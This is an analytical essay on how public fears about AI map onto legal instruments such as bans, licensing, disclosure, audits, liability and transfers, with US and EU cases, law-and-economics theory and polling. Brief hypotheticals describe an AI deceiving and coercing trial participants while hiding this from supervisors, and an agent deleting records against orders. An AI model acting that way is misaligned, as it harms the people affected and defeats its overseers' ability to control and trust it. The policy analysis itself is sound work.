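# How different public fears about AI translate into different regulatory designs

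## What would it mean for a fear to shape a law?

Governments use several kinds of legal tools to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and people worry about it for several different reasons. Some expect it to take their jobs. Others worry about unfair decisions on loans or benefits, systems that nobody can stop, or human extinction. Public worry is only one of the things that shape a law, so it takes evidence to tell whether each worry leads to its own kind of law.

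Two American measures from September 2026 show how widely regulatory tools can differ. On September 30, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 951. Employers in California already had to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), if the layoff results wholly or substantially from AI or other automation, the employer must now also list the job functions that the technology will take over. The employer can still go ahead with the layoff. A week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled a bill that would forbid anyone to build superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators would face up to 20 years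 in prison.

A worry about jobs went with some extra lines on a form, and a worry about runaway machines went with a proposal to outlaw a line of research. The difference in fear may not explain the difference in tool, because the two measures differ in other ways too. A union federation sponsored the California bill and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, as Xinhua reported in *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). California also already had a layoff-notice statute it could amend. The superintelligence bill is still only a bill, with "long odds" in Congress according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, “slow it down”’* (2026).

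### Four fears and six instruments

Fear of job loss is the fear that AI will replace workers or make their work worth less. Fear of bias is the fear that automated systems will treat people unfairly, for instance because of their race or sex, in decisions such as hiring, credit or policing. Fear of loss of control is the fear that advanced systems will act against instructions or resist attempts to stop them, whether the resulting harm is small or large. Fear of extinction is the fear that AI could end human life or permanently remove humans from power.

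Loss of control and extinction are different fears, though they are easily confused. An AI agent that deletes a company's records against orders is out of control, but it doesn't kill anyone. Extinction could also come from a perfectly obedient system, if it helped a terrorist make a virus that kills everyone. In politics, the two fears often appear together. Sanders defended his bill to the Associated Press by saying that a superintelligence "could act independently of human control", while Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the same bill, expected an "existential catastrophe".

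An instrument is the tool a law uses to change behaviour. Six instruments cover most of what governments have tried or proposed for AI, and all six are much older than AI.

| Instrument | What the law does | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids a use, a product or a line of development, permanently or for a time (a moratorium) | Many countries forbid asbestos in new buildings |
| Licensing | Forbids an activity until an authority has approved it | A company may not sell a new drug until a regulator approves it |
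| Disclosure rule | Requires someone to tell users, workers, the public or an authority something, with no duty to change the product | Food labels list ingredients |
| Audit or impact assessment | Requires a check for stated harms, by the maker, the user or an outsider | A builder studies a dam's effects on the river before construction |
| Liability | Makes those responsible for harm pay for it afterwards, through the courts | A manufacturer compensates a customer whom a faulty product injured |
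| Transfer | Moves money to people who lose out, through benefits, retraining or a dedicated tax | Unemployment insurance |

Actual measures mix these instruments. The Sanders and Casar bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence, a moratorium on other advanced development until federal safety rules exist, and then a licensing scheme that would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed. Any accurate count of instruments therefore has to record all three.

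### The route from fear to law

For a fear to end up in a statute, people first have to be worried. The issue then has to gain salience, which is how much it matters to people when nobody prompts them. Many people will tell a pollster that they are concerned about something they never otherwise think about, and a legislator has little reason to act on that. Next, somebody has to frame the issue by presenting it so that one cause, harm or remedy stands out. Then somebody has to draft a bill, and a majority has to vote for it, usually after amending it. The fear can drop out or change at any of these steps.

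Political scientists have studied the framing step as problem definition, and a standard starting point is Deborah Stone's article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, in Political Science Quarterly (1989). Stone sorts the stories people tell about a problem's cause into four types, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. An accidental cause is nobody's fault, like a hurricane. A cause is intentional when someone knowingly did harm, like a company that put profit ahead of pollution control. With a mechanical cause, a machine or a routine carries out what someone designed it to do, and with an inadvertent cause, people act on purpose but get results they did not intend. A hiring program that rejects women could fit at least three of these types, and each assigns the blame, and so the burden of reform,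 differently.

In *The Politics of Problem Definition*, Rochefort and Cobb describe a persistent conflict over where problems come from, what they signify and what kinds of solution to seek. If they are right, people are already arguing about the remedy while they still appear to be arguing about the facts. That argument continues after drafting begins. In an earlier article, *Problem Definition, Agenda Access, and Policy Choice* (1993), Rochefort and Cobb traced problem definition from raising an issue to designing and enacting a programme, though they thought the concept was still immature as a tool of analysis.

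John Kingdon's account, from his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, gives less support to the idea that fears select laws. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, presents it as a theory of policymaking when there is more than one way to think about the same problem. Kingdon described three parallel streams. In the problem stream, events and complaints make people see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and changes of government. The idea grew out of the 1972 "garbage can" model. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts that in this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably.

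Major change needs the three streams to meet during a "window of opportunity". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that these windows are short. Attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so a solution may have to exist before the problem gets attention, and most windows close unused. If Kingdon is right, a scare about AI may determine when a legislature acts, while the choice of instrument depends on whose proposal was ready. Fear would then predict the date of a law better than its content, unless specialists had prepared a different proposal for each fear.

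*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how a fear gains public attention. It argues that people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and that two social pressures add to this effect. People with little information of their own adopt what others seem to believe, and people who privately doubt it keep quiet or agree aloud to protect their reputations. Each public expression of the fear makes it easier to recall and more plausible, which prompts further expressions. Kuran and Sunstein call this loop an availability cascade and the people who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs", whom they find in government, business and the media as well as among activists.

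Their main example, Love Canal, follows a local fear all the way to a federal law. Between 1942 and 1953 a chemical company dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste in the canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State, and a neighbourhood later grew up around it. The canal overflowed in 1976. Early in 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found toxic substances there but judged the levels unthreatening. That summer a resident, Lois Gibbs, read alarming newspaper stories, started a petition and became the campaign's public face. The state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. By 1980 polls showed that 80 percent of Americans favoured prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion for clean-up over five years. Follow-up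 studies by the state found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

Kuran and Sunstein wanted to shield regulators from public pressure, so they had reason to choose a case in which, on their reading, the public was wrong. That hardly matters for the link between fear and law, since a mistaken fear can move a legislature as well as a sound one. It is more awkward for that link that the EPA had been drafting an ambitious law on contaminated sites before the 1978 news stories frightened the country, which they mention almost in passing. They judge the publicity crucial to the law's passage, and it probably was, but the earlier drafting is about what Kingdon would expect.

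### The strong version of the thesis

The legal scholar Claire Boine makes the boldest claim on the other side in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), where she argues that "narrative choice is a form of governance". She uses "narratives" to mean both public metaphors and experts' mental models of what AI is. Her main evidence is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, in which she finds two pictures of AI, one layered on the other.

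The older picture of AI took shape from about 2016, through a series of scandals. Amazon built a recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The Dutch tax authority's software wrongly flagged thousands of families as benefit cheats. In this picture, AI is software that sorts people, the harms are discrimination and opacity, and the fitting responses are transparency, impact assessments, human oversight and bans on certain uses. Boine argues that the Act's drafters had these cases in mind, and that its list of high-risk uses (hiring, credit, education, law enforcement, migration) closely matches them.

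Then ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and fitted none of the draft's categories. There was little evidence about the harms of such general-purpose systems, but some researchers worried about human-level AI had a theory that capability grows predictably with the computing power used in training, and that risk grows with capability. They proposed using computing power as the trigger for extra duties, and the legislators agreed. The Act presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers of such models must assess risks, test against attacks, secure their systems and report incidents.

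Boine's most telling example is companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance and which both pictures missed. They run on fairly modest models and are not on the high-risk list, so they may escape the Act's strictest duties. Yet a 14-year-old boy killed himself after one of them encouraged him to. This is the closest the essay comes to a control case, because the harm was serious but had no established story behind it, and the Act left a gap. It is not a clean control, since drafters who did not know about the harm would have left the same gap.

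The evidence also allows other explanations. Boine notes that the Act is fundamentally a product safety law, and the EU had regulated products this way for decades. She also notes that policymakers consulted the believers in scaling, so access to the drafters may have mattered as much as the story itself. The Act's two layers also use fairly similar tools. The older layer contains some outright bans, but both rely heavily on assessments and duties to inform. The layers differ much more in which systems they cover. Boine's case therefore better supports the claim that stories determine what a law covers than the claim that they determine which tools it uses.

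### What would count as evidence

In the weakest sense, a fear predicts a regulatory tool if knowing the fear behind a measure helps us guess which tool the measure uses. For example, the share of bans among measures motivated by fear of extinction would have to differ from the share among all AI measures. A stricter test is whether that difference remains when we compare measures with the same party, sponsors and legal tradition. Only then would we be justified in saying that fears *shape* laws rather than merely appear alongside them.

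Both tests require fears that vary. If the same people fear extinction, bias and job loss, all to the same degree, researchers cannot trace an instrument to one fear over another. The superintelligence bill is a poor test because its supporters voice two fears at once. The instruments must vary too. If a legislature responds to every problem with a disclosure rule, fear might explain how many laws pass but not their form.

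To shape a law, a fear must also come before somebody first settles on the instrument, not merely before enactment. Love Canal came before the Superfund law but after the EPA had started drafting it. Sometimes the order is reversed. Kuran and Sunstein describe corporate campaigners who already want limits on lawsuits and publicise enormous damages awards to build support for them. Fear and policy can also reinforce each other. Boine describes how American policymakers cast AI as a new Cold War with China and adopted measures to contain it. In her view, this probably pushed China to race harder and so seemed to confirm the original fear.

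*Whither the Funnel of Causality* revisits a device that the political scientist Richard Simeon championed for sorting the rival causes of a policy, a "funnel of causality" that runs from broad social conditions down to the decision itself. Simeon also split policy into scope (how much government does), means (how it does it) and distribution (who gains and who pays). Regulatory instruments belong under means. The distinction matters because a fear may well explain why a government acted without affecting the means it chose. In the California case, the rival causes are a union sponsor, a business lobby, and an old statute to which a disclosure duty was the simplest addition.

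California's SB 951 also shows why introduced bills and enacted laws need separate counts, because bills are evidence of what advocates want and laws are evidence of what survives bargaining. Early versions would have required 90 days' notice, given displaced workers at larger firms a right of first bid on other positions there, and made employers who failed to give notice liable for up to 60 days of back pay. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a later version that required 60 days' notice and applied to layoffs of 50 or more workers. The final law dropped the job rights and the back pay. Littler, an employment law firm, notes in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) that it leaves the old statute's coverage thresholds, notice period and penalties unchanged. Coding the early text would therefore link fear of job loss to job protection and liability, while coding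 the final text would link it to disclosure.

Motives are even harder to establish. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, gives loss of control as the reason for the bill and cites recent incidents at AI companies. It also attacks "AI oligarchs", and Sanders had introduced a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies in June 2026 to pay for a public wealth fund. A long-standing distrust of big companies could account for both proposals. Newsom is a possible presidential candidate in a year when, according to the Associated Press, such candidates have hurried to show that they take AI seriously. The stated fears may still be sincere, but a speech is weak evidence of what caused a law. Drafting dates, sponsors, amendments and the sponsor's record on other technologies are better evidence,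 because a politician cannot adjust them as easily to suit the audience.

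## Which instrument should each fear lead to, in theory?

A legislature that wanted only to prevent a feared harm at the lowest total cost would choose its instrument based on the harm itself, asking who can foresee it and whether the people responsible could ever pay for it. Economists of law studied this choice long before AI, mostly for accidents and pollution. Applying their reasoning to each fear gives an expected instrument to compare with real laws.

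### Four factors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability, which makes a firm pay after an accident, with safety regulation, which makes it meet requirements beforehand. He identified four factors that determine which is better at making people careful in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984.

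The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves each firm to decide how careful to be, which works well if the firm understands its own risks better than any official does. If the authority knows more, regulation has the advantage. Liability also works better when the firm could pay for the harm in full. A firm has no financial reason to care about damages beyond the point of bankruptcy, and lawyers call a firm that couldn't pay them judgment-proof. The firm must also expect somebody to sue, and victims may not know what hurt them, or may each have lost too little to hire a lawyer. Administrative costs matter too. Courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless firms alike. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) cites estimates that the liability system uses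 up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Shavell also thought that existing law broadly follows these factors. Courts mostly handle ordinary accidents, while regulators directly constrain serious hazards to health and the environment. If he is right, the theory can be used to predict law as well as to design it, and AI law should show the same pattern. One odd statute would not refute the theory, because it predicts only the broad pattern.

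### A trillion-dollar accident

A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the argument into formulas. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and h the harm an accident would do. The total cost to society is

x + p(x) × h

and the best level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest. Under liability the firm makes a different sum as small as it can:

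x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that somebody sues, y is the value of everything the firm owns, and min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. If a suit is certain and the firm can pay in full, the two sums are equal and self-interest leads the firm to take the right level of care, but otherwise it takes too little.

Suppose an AI developer worth $10 billion releases a system with a 0.1% risk of doing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than $10 billion, so even if it is certain to be sued, its expected liability is only $10 million, a hundredth of the expected harm. If $50 million of extra testing would halve the risk, it would reduce expected harm by $500 million, ten times its cost. But it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $5 million, so the developer won't pay for it. The developer also gains nothing from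 a precaution that would reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion, because either amount would bankrupt it.

The largest AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion. With $500 billion to lose, the same developer would face an expected liability of $500 million and would pay for the testing. However, a company's market value mostly reflects the profits that investors expect, and those could vanish after a disaster on this scale, so courts could probably collect much less than $500 billion.

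In the model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Unusually safe firms then spend too much on care, and unusually dangerous ones spend too little. Shavell shows that regulation does better than liability when lawsuits are unlikely, when firms own little compared with the harm they could do, or when firms resemble one another. Using both is often best, with the standard as a minimum and the threat of lawsuits pushing riskier firms to exceed it. But if that threat is weak enough, liability adds nothing because no firm exceeds the minimum.

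Courts can raise damages to make up for wrongdoers who escape liability. If only one wrongdoer in four has to pay, awarding four times the harm makes the expected payment equal to the harm. Raising damages doesn't help when the defendant has run out of money. Escaping liability is mostly a problem with bias, and inability to pay is mostly a problem with catastrophe, so the two call for different remedies even before regulation is considered.

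### Can lawsuits deter a catastrophe?

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), makes the most ambitious case for liability. Tort law lets injured people sue those who harmed them, but Weil accepts that no court could enforce an award after a catastrophe, because the company would be bankrupt or the courts would have stopped working. He wants courts to make companies pay for near misses instead, through punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation.

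In Weil's example, an AI system has to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying a system like this carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would have the company pay each participant a further $20 million to cover that $2 billion.

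The scheme depends on near misses happening. In the case of the $10 billion developer, the punitive award would be $1 billion, which it could pay. But suppose that only one in ten deployments this risky leads to a near miss that reaches a court. The developer then expects to pay $100 million, a tenth of the harm it risks. A court could make up for this by multiplying the award by ten, but that would take the developer's entire $10 billion. If near misses are rarer still, the developer is judgment-proof again. Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly when near misses are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect them to be. In an online discussion, he also conceded that companies might learn to eliminate near misses without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He would therefore allow these damages only where the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm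 also reduce the risk of the large one.

Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts traditionally require malice or recklessness, though state courts or legislatures could change that rule. Courts are also reluctant, on due process grounds, to award punitive damages that are a high multiple of the compensation, and in the clinical trial the multiple is 200. An ordinary statute could not simply remove that limit, because due process is a constitutional guarantee. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, but Weil makes the good point that a regulator has to make the same estimate, and has to do so before any system has failed and provided evidence about the risk.

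His other proposal is compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that the developer pays for the risk as soon as it deploys the system. For the $10 billion developer, a policy covering $50 billion would have a fair premium of about $50 million. That is five times its expected liability without insurance, but only a twentieth of the expected harm. A policy for the full $1 trillion would have a premium equal to the expected harm, but only an insurer with $1 trillion could honour it. Shavell points out that insurance makes firms more careful only if the insurer can observe how careful they are and price accordingly. For AI, the insurer would need to be able to judge whether a model is safe.

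A developer is not allowed to deploy if no insurer will sell it a policy and it cannot cover the risk itself. Weil admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid" of liability and prior regulation. It is fairly close to licensing, with an insurer in place of the authority. So when the possible harm is large enough, even a committed advocate of lawsuits supports something close to prior approval.

Weil's best argument for liability is that it encourages safety research. Regulators can make companies adopt existing safety practices, but they are badly placed to make anyone invent new ones. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful, so it rewards every reduction in risk, including those from methods nobody has thought of yet. Negligence, the more common rule, does not hold a company liable if it took reasonable care.

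### Applying the factors to each fear

Shavell compares liability with regulation, by which he means a safety standard. Choosing between a notice, an audit, a licence and a ban requires extending the same factors beyond that comparison.

Bias in automated decisions becomes visible only when somebody compares many of them. An applicant whom a hiring program turns down can't tell from that one rejection whether the program is fair. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) retells a case from American health care, where insurers and large health systems used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra help. The algorithm judged patients' needs by what their care had cost. Because of social factors and unequal health care, Black patients had cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The algorithm therefore underrated their needs, which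 cut the number of Black patients it selected by more than half. No single patient could have discovered this, and it took a team of researchers with data on many patients to do so.

The companies behind such systems can usually pay damages, so the weak point of liability is that people may not sue. An audit supplies the missing comparison, and a notice tells people that software judged them, so they know to ask about it. Both make lawsuits more likely to succeed, so they should accompany liability for discrimination, not replace it. Audits are also hard to base on an agreed standard, since Kaminski notes that people disagree about what counts as bias and that a neutral measure is nearly impossible.

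Job loss hardly fits the accident model. When a company replaces its translators with software, the software has worked as intended, and no extra care by its maker would have saved the jobs. Part of what the translators lose also goes to other people as lower prices or higher profits, so preventing the loss would mean giving up those gains. That leaves compensation. Shavell argues that lawsuits cost far more to run than insurance, so if nobody needs a reason to be more careful, "it would be best to dispense with the liability system" and insure people instead. Unemployment benefits are insurance of this kind. In theory, job loss should therefore lead to transfers, along with advance notice to give workers time to look for other work.

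People who think mass unemployment does damage beyond lost wages, for instance to whole towns, have a reason to want a tax on automation equal to the value of that damage. The tax would also slow automation. A ban on replacing people makes sense mainly to those who think certain work should be done by humans, whatever the drawbacks.

Fear of losing control covers harms of very different sizes. If an AI agent wipes a company's records, the company knows something went wrong and can probably trace it to a supplier who can pay. Liability should be able to handle much of this kind of harm, although Kaminski reports that many scholars doubt it can. Opaque systems make it hard to prove what caused a harm, and programmers often cannot foresee what their systems will do. When the possible damage exceeds what the developer owns, as in the trillion-dollar accident, the developer cannot pay for all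 of it, so the case for checks before release is stronger.

Developers know their systems much better than officials do, which would normally favour liability. But Weil himself points out that nobody yet knows how to build AI that stays safe however capable it becomes. When developers and officials both lack knowledge, compulsory testing helps by producing some. Testing becomes licensing when the developer has to wait for an authority to accept the results before release. The theory favours licensing where a bad release could do more damage than the developer could pay for.

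Nuclear power already combines several of these instruments. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance and limits their liability, while regulators impose detailed safety rules. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung suggested the Act as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, whereas no set of rules would ensure the safety of arbitrarily capable AI "short of enforcing a global ban" on models above some threshold.

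He meant this as an argument for liability, but for anyone who fears extinction it is a good argument for the ban. After extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit or hear it. In Shavell's model, a firm that can never be sued spends nothing on care. Real developers would spend something because they would die too, but they would have no financial reason to consider everyone else's lives. The state therefore has to act before the harm occurs.

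Fear of extinction should lead to either licensing or a ban, depending on whether a test can distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones. Licensing requires such a test, so people who believe that one exists, or soon will, can support licensing and keep the benefits of the safe systems. Those who think a dangerous system could pass every available test will see little value in a licence and will want a ban, at least until the tests improve. Two people can therefore fear extinction equally and still disagree about which instrument to use.

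### What "risk" takes for granted

The reasoning so far treats the harms of AI as risks to be weighed against the cost of reducing them. Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that treating them this way is itself a substantial choice. She finds lawmakers in the United States and the European Union converging on "risk regulation", in which someone assesses a system's dangers in advance and reduces them. She sees good reasons for some of this, since it can improve a whole system at once and nobody has to prove who caused which injury. But it typically assumes that people will use the technology despite its harms, so officials ask how to fix a hiring tool but seldom whether employers should have one.

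One of her examples is NarxCare, software that scores patients for their risk of opioid abuse. The patients it marks as "doctor-shoppers", who go from doctor to doctor for drugs, are often cancer patients who have to see several specialists. At least eight American states use its scores. Researchers have criticised such programmes on many grounds, yet few people seriously propose ending them. Kaminski adds that risk regulation can make political decisions look technical, rarely compensates the injured, and best handles harms that are easy to count.

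If Kaminski is right, fear may matter less to the choice of instrument than the four factors imply. Legislators who use risk assessment by habit will answer bias and loss of control with much the same paperwork. But people who reject the assumption that the technology will be used may answer bias with a ban, because they find a use unacceptable at any error rate. Shavell's framework can also lead to a ban, since it considers how much of an activity takes place as well as how carefully, and the best amount may be none. But it gets there by comparing costs and benefits, while someone who objects on principle does not. Kaminski's survey of the tools of AI risk regulation includes precautionary bans, so the assumption of use is a strong tendency with exceptions.

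### Instruments that may not work

An instrument can suit the harm and still fail because nobody can operate it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether disclosure, registration (a kind of disclosure rule that requires telling an authority that a system exists), licensing and auditing are feasible for AI. Guha and colleagues find little consensus even on which harms regulation should address. In their view, computer scientists propose technical solutions that may be illegal, while lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible.

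Licensing shows the difficulty most clearly. In a policy brief on the same research, Stanford HAI (2023), the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes that a licensing scheme needs a dedicated agency, criteria for who must apply, and standards for evaluating systems before they reach the market. Setting these up would take months, if not years. Licensing could even make the public less safe. The burden would fall hardest on those with the fewest resources, which could hold back useful safety research and leave the market to a handful of rich companies.

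Many of the same concerns apply to the other three instruments, according to the brief. Disclosure achieves little if nobody can check what companies report. A register needs a definition of which systems belong on it. Auditors need a standard, and even experts disagree about what it should be for bias. Bans and transfers are not among the four instruments, but a ban on a type of AI also needs a workable definition of what it forbids and some way to detect violations.

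The objection about delay has lost some force since 2023. In June 2026 an American executive order created a voluntary framework for frontier labs to share their models with federal evaluators, so part of the necessary system already exists. But according to the Hoover Institution, the order rules out any reading of it as authorising mandatory licensing, so the remaining obstacle is partly political.

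We should expect these practical problems to push real laws towards disclosure whatever the fear, and most strongly where the theory calls for licensing. A legislature in a hurry will tend to choose whatever existing offices can run, and a duty to send in a form is easier to run than a licensing system. Fear would still have some influence if laws about extinction, for example, contained more bans and licences than laws about bias.

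### The predictions

In the table, "main" marks the instruments that best fit the harm, "supporting" marks those that help alongside them, and "minor" marks those that contribute little. Compulsory testing counts as an audit.

| Instrument | Bias | Job loss | Loss of control | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Minor, except for uses that people reject on principle | Minor | Minor, unless no test can show that a very dangerous system is safe | Main, if no test can show that a system is safe |
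| Licensing | Minor | Minor | Main, where the harm could exceed what the developer can pay | Main, if a reliable test exists |
| Disclosure rule | Main: notice that software made the decision | Main: advance notice of layoffs | Supporting: reports of failures | Supporting: tells the authority who is building what |
| Audit or impact assessment | Main: comparison of results across groups | Minor | Main: testing before release | Supporting: evidence for a licence |
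| Liability | Supporting: lawsuits that audits and notices make possible | Minor | Main for small, traceable harms; supporting for large ones | Minor, except through near misses |
| Transfer | Minor | Main: benefits, retraining or a dedicated tax | Minor | Minor |

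## What do people fear about AI, and do different fears go with different rules?

The public has no reason to choose rules by Shavell's economic criteria. Someone who fears a harm may want to ban it even where economists would compensate the people harmed, or may accept any rule at all. In polls about both fears and rules, mostly from the United States and Britain, majorities voice several fears at once and support nearly every rule described to them, so it is hard to connect a particular fear with a particular rule.

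### The fears people report

In a September 2026 poll, 73% of American adults said they were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The wording makes concern easy to express, because even a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sensibly be concerned that AI "could potentially" cause it.

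When the polling company YouGov asked Americans in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Even the figure for liberals is lower than Quinnipiac's for the whole public, probably in large part because the questions are worded differently. In Britain, YouGov found in December 2025 that 75% were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, which might mean extinction or something much milder. After a series of warnings about AI in September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry there was growing.

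The fear that AI could cause human extinction is older than most AI law. Monmouth University found that 44% of Americans worried in 2015 that AI might one day threaten the existence of the human race, and 55% did in January 2023. The fear was common more than a decade before Sanders and Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, so it cannot alone explain the timing of their proposal.

Many people also fear losing control of AI, but more Americans see its misuse by other people as the greater concern. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The 33% includes only those who fear autonomous AI more than misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

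Misuse is hard to place among the four fears because it ranges from a terrorist creating a virus to a thief emptying a bank account. It also calls for somewhat different rules than loss of control does. For example, testing whether a model obeys instructions doesn't stop a criminal from giving it harmful ones. A legislature responding to the 52% would look first at who can use powerful models and for what.

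At least as many people worry about job loss. In March 2026, seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's earlier release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in April, 56% of voters said AI mostly hurts job creation and 21% said it helps. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in a June survey that this worry was rising.

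British opinion is similar. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 57% of the public expect widespread unemployment, while only 17% think AI will create at least as many jobs as it removes. Employers are much more hopeful, with 48% expecting at least as many new jobs as losses. Yet 64% of employers worry about the economic impact of AI job losses, nearly as many as the 69% of workers who do, so some employers must hold both views.

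Pollsters tend to study fear of bias by asking about particular decisions. In August 2026, between 45% and 54% of Americans wanted no AI used in hiring, lending, parole and similar decisions, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). Some presumably expect the software to discriminate. Others may think that it makes too many mistakes, or that people deserve a human decision-maker, but the answers do not separate these reasons.

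The fears overlap heavily. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 American adults on September 24–28, 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, as Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). If 80% hold each view, at least 60% must hold both. Most Americans therefore want the government to act on both matters, and polls of this kind can't show which rule goes with which worry.

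### What people bring up themselves

Asking about human survival brings it to mind, so the 73% is weak evidence of how much people think about it unprompted. When interviewers ask Britons to name the most likely causes of human extinction without offering a list, only about one in ten mention AI, far fewer than mention climate change or nuclear weapons.

YouGov has also used an AI interviewer to hold open-ended conversations about AI with people in the UK. In these, 32% raised misuse and harms such as fraud, scams and deepfakes, and 26% raised ethics, fairness and social impact. Fear of bias is only one part of the second category. Because the conversations were about AI from the start, they show which worries about AI come to mind, but not how important people consider AI compared with issues such as rents or hospitals.

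When American voters have to say whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worries them more, they lean towards economic disruption, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver in the Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), fits this pattern. He said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. But he also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody, and said people relate to it, so a poll that let him pick several fears would have counted him as worried about both.

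People can be concerned about extinction and still think it unlikely. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. The risks ranged from invasions of privacy and economic instability to terrorists with AI weapons and the collapse of civilisation. Both groups rated existential risks as much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much worse if they happened. Someone with these views has good reason to tell Quinnipiac's pollsters that they are "very concerned" about extinction, and otherwise to talk about jobs.

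Legislators who respond to the issues foremost in voters' minds would therefore hear more about jobs and scams than about extinction, even though many people express concern about all three in polls. They would also hear about matters outside the four fears. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres, which house AI computers, had become a prominent issue in major races before the November 2026 elections.

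### The rules people want

Pollsters usually describe one rule and ask whether people support it. Their wording rarely matches a legal instrument exactly, so the left-hand column of the table gives the nearest one. Two of the sources are advocacy groups that favour regulating AI: Demand Progress (2025), which surveyed 2,000 adults, and Public Citizen (2026), which collected results from other polls.

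| Nearest instrument | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, for a time | Stopping work on powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | 30% chose this from four options; 47% chose slowing down |
| Licensing | Making companies prove that a system is safe before release (Demand Progress, October 2025) | 76% yes, 12% no |
| Licensing or audit | Making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | 86% support, 9% oppose |
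| Disclosure rule | Several duties to reveal the use of AI, for instance when schools evaluate students with it (Rutgers, August 2026) | Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of them |
| Not specified | Government action to prevent job loss from AI (Ipsos, March 2026, in Public Citizen) | Almost 75% in favour |

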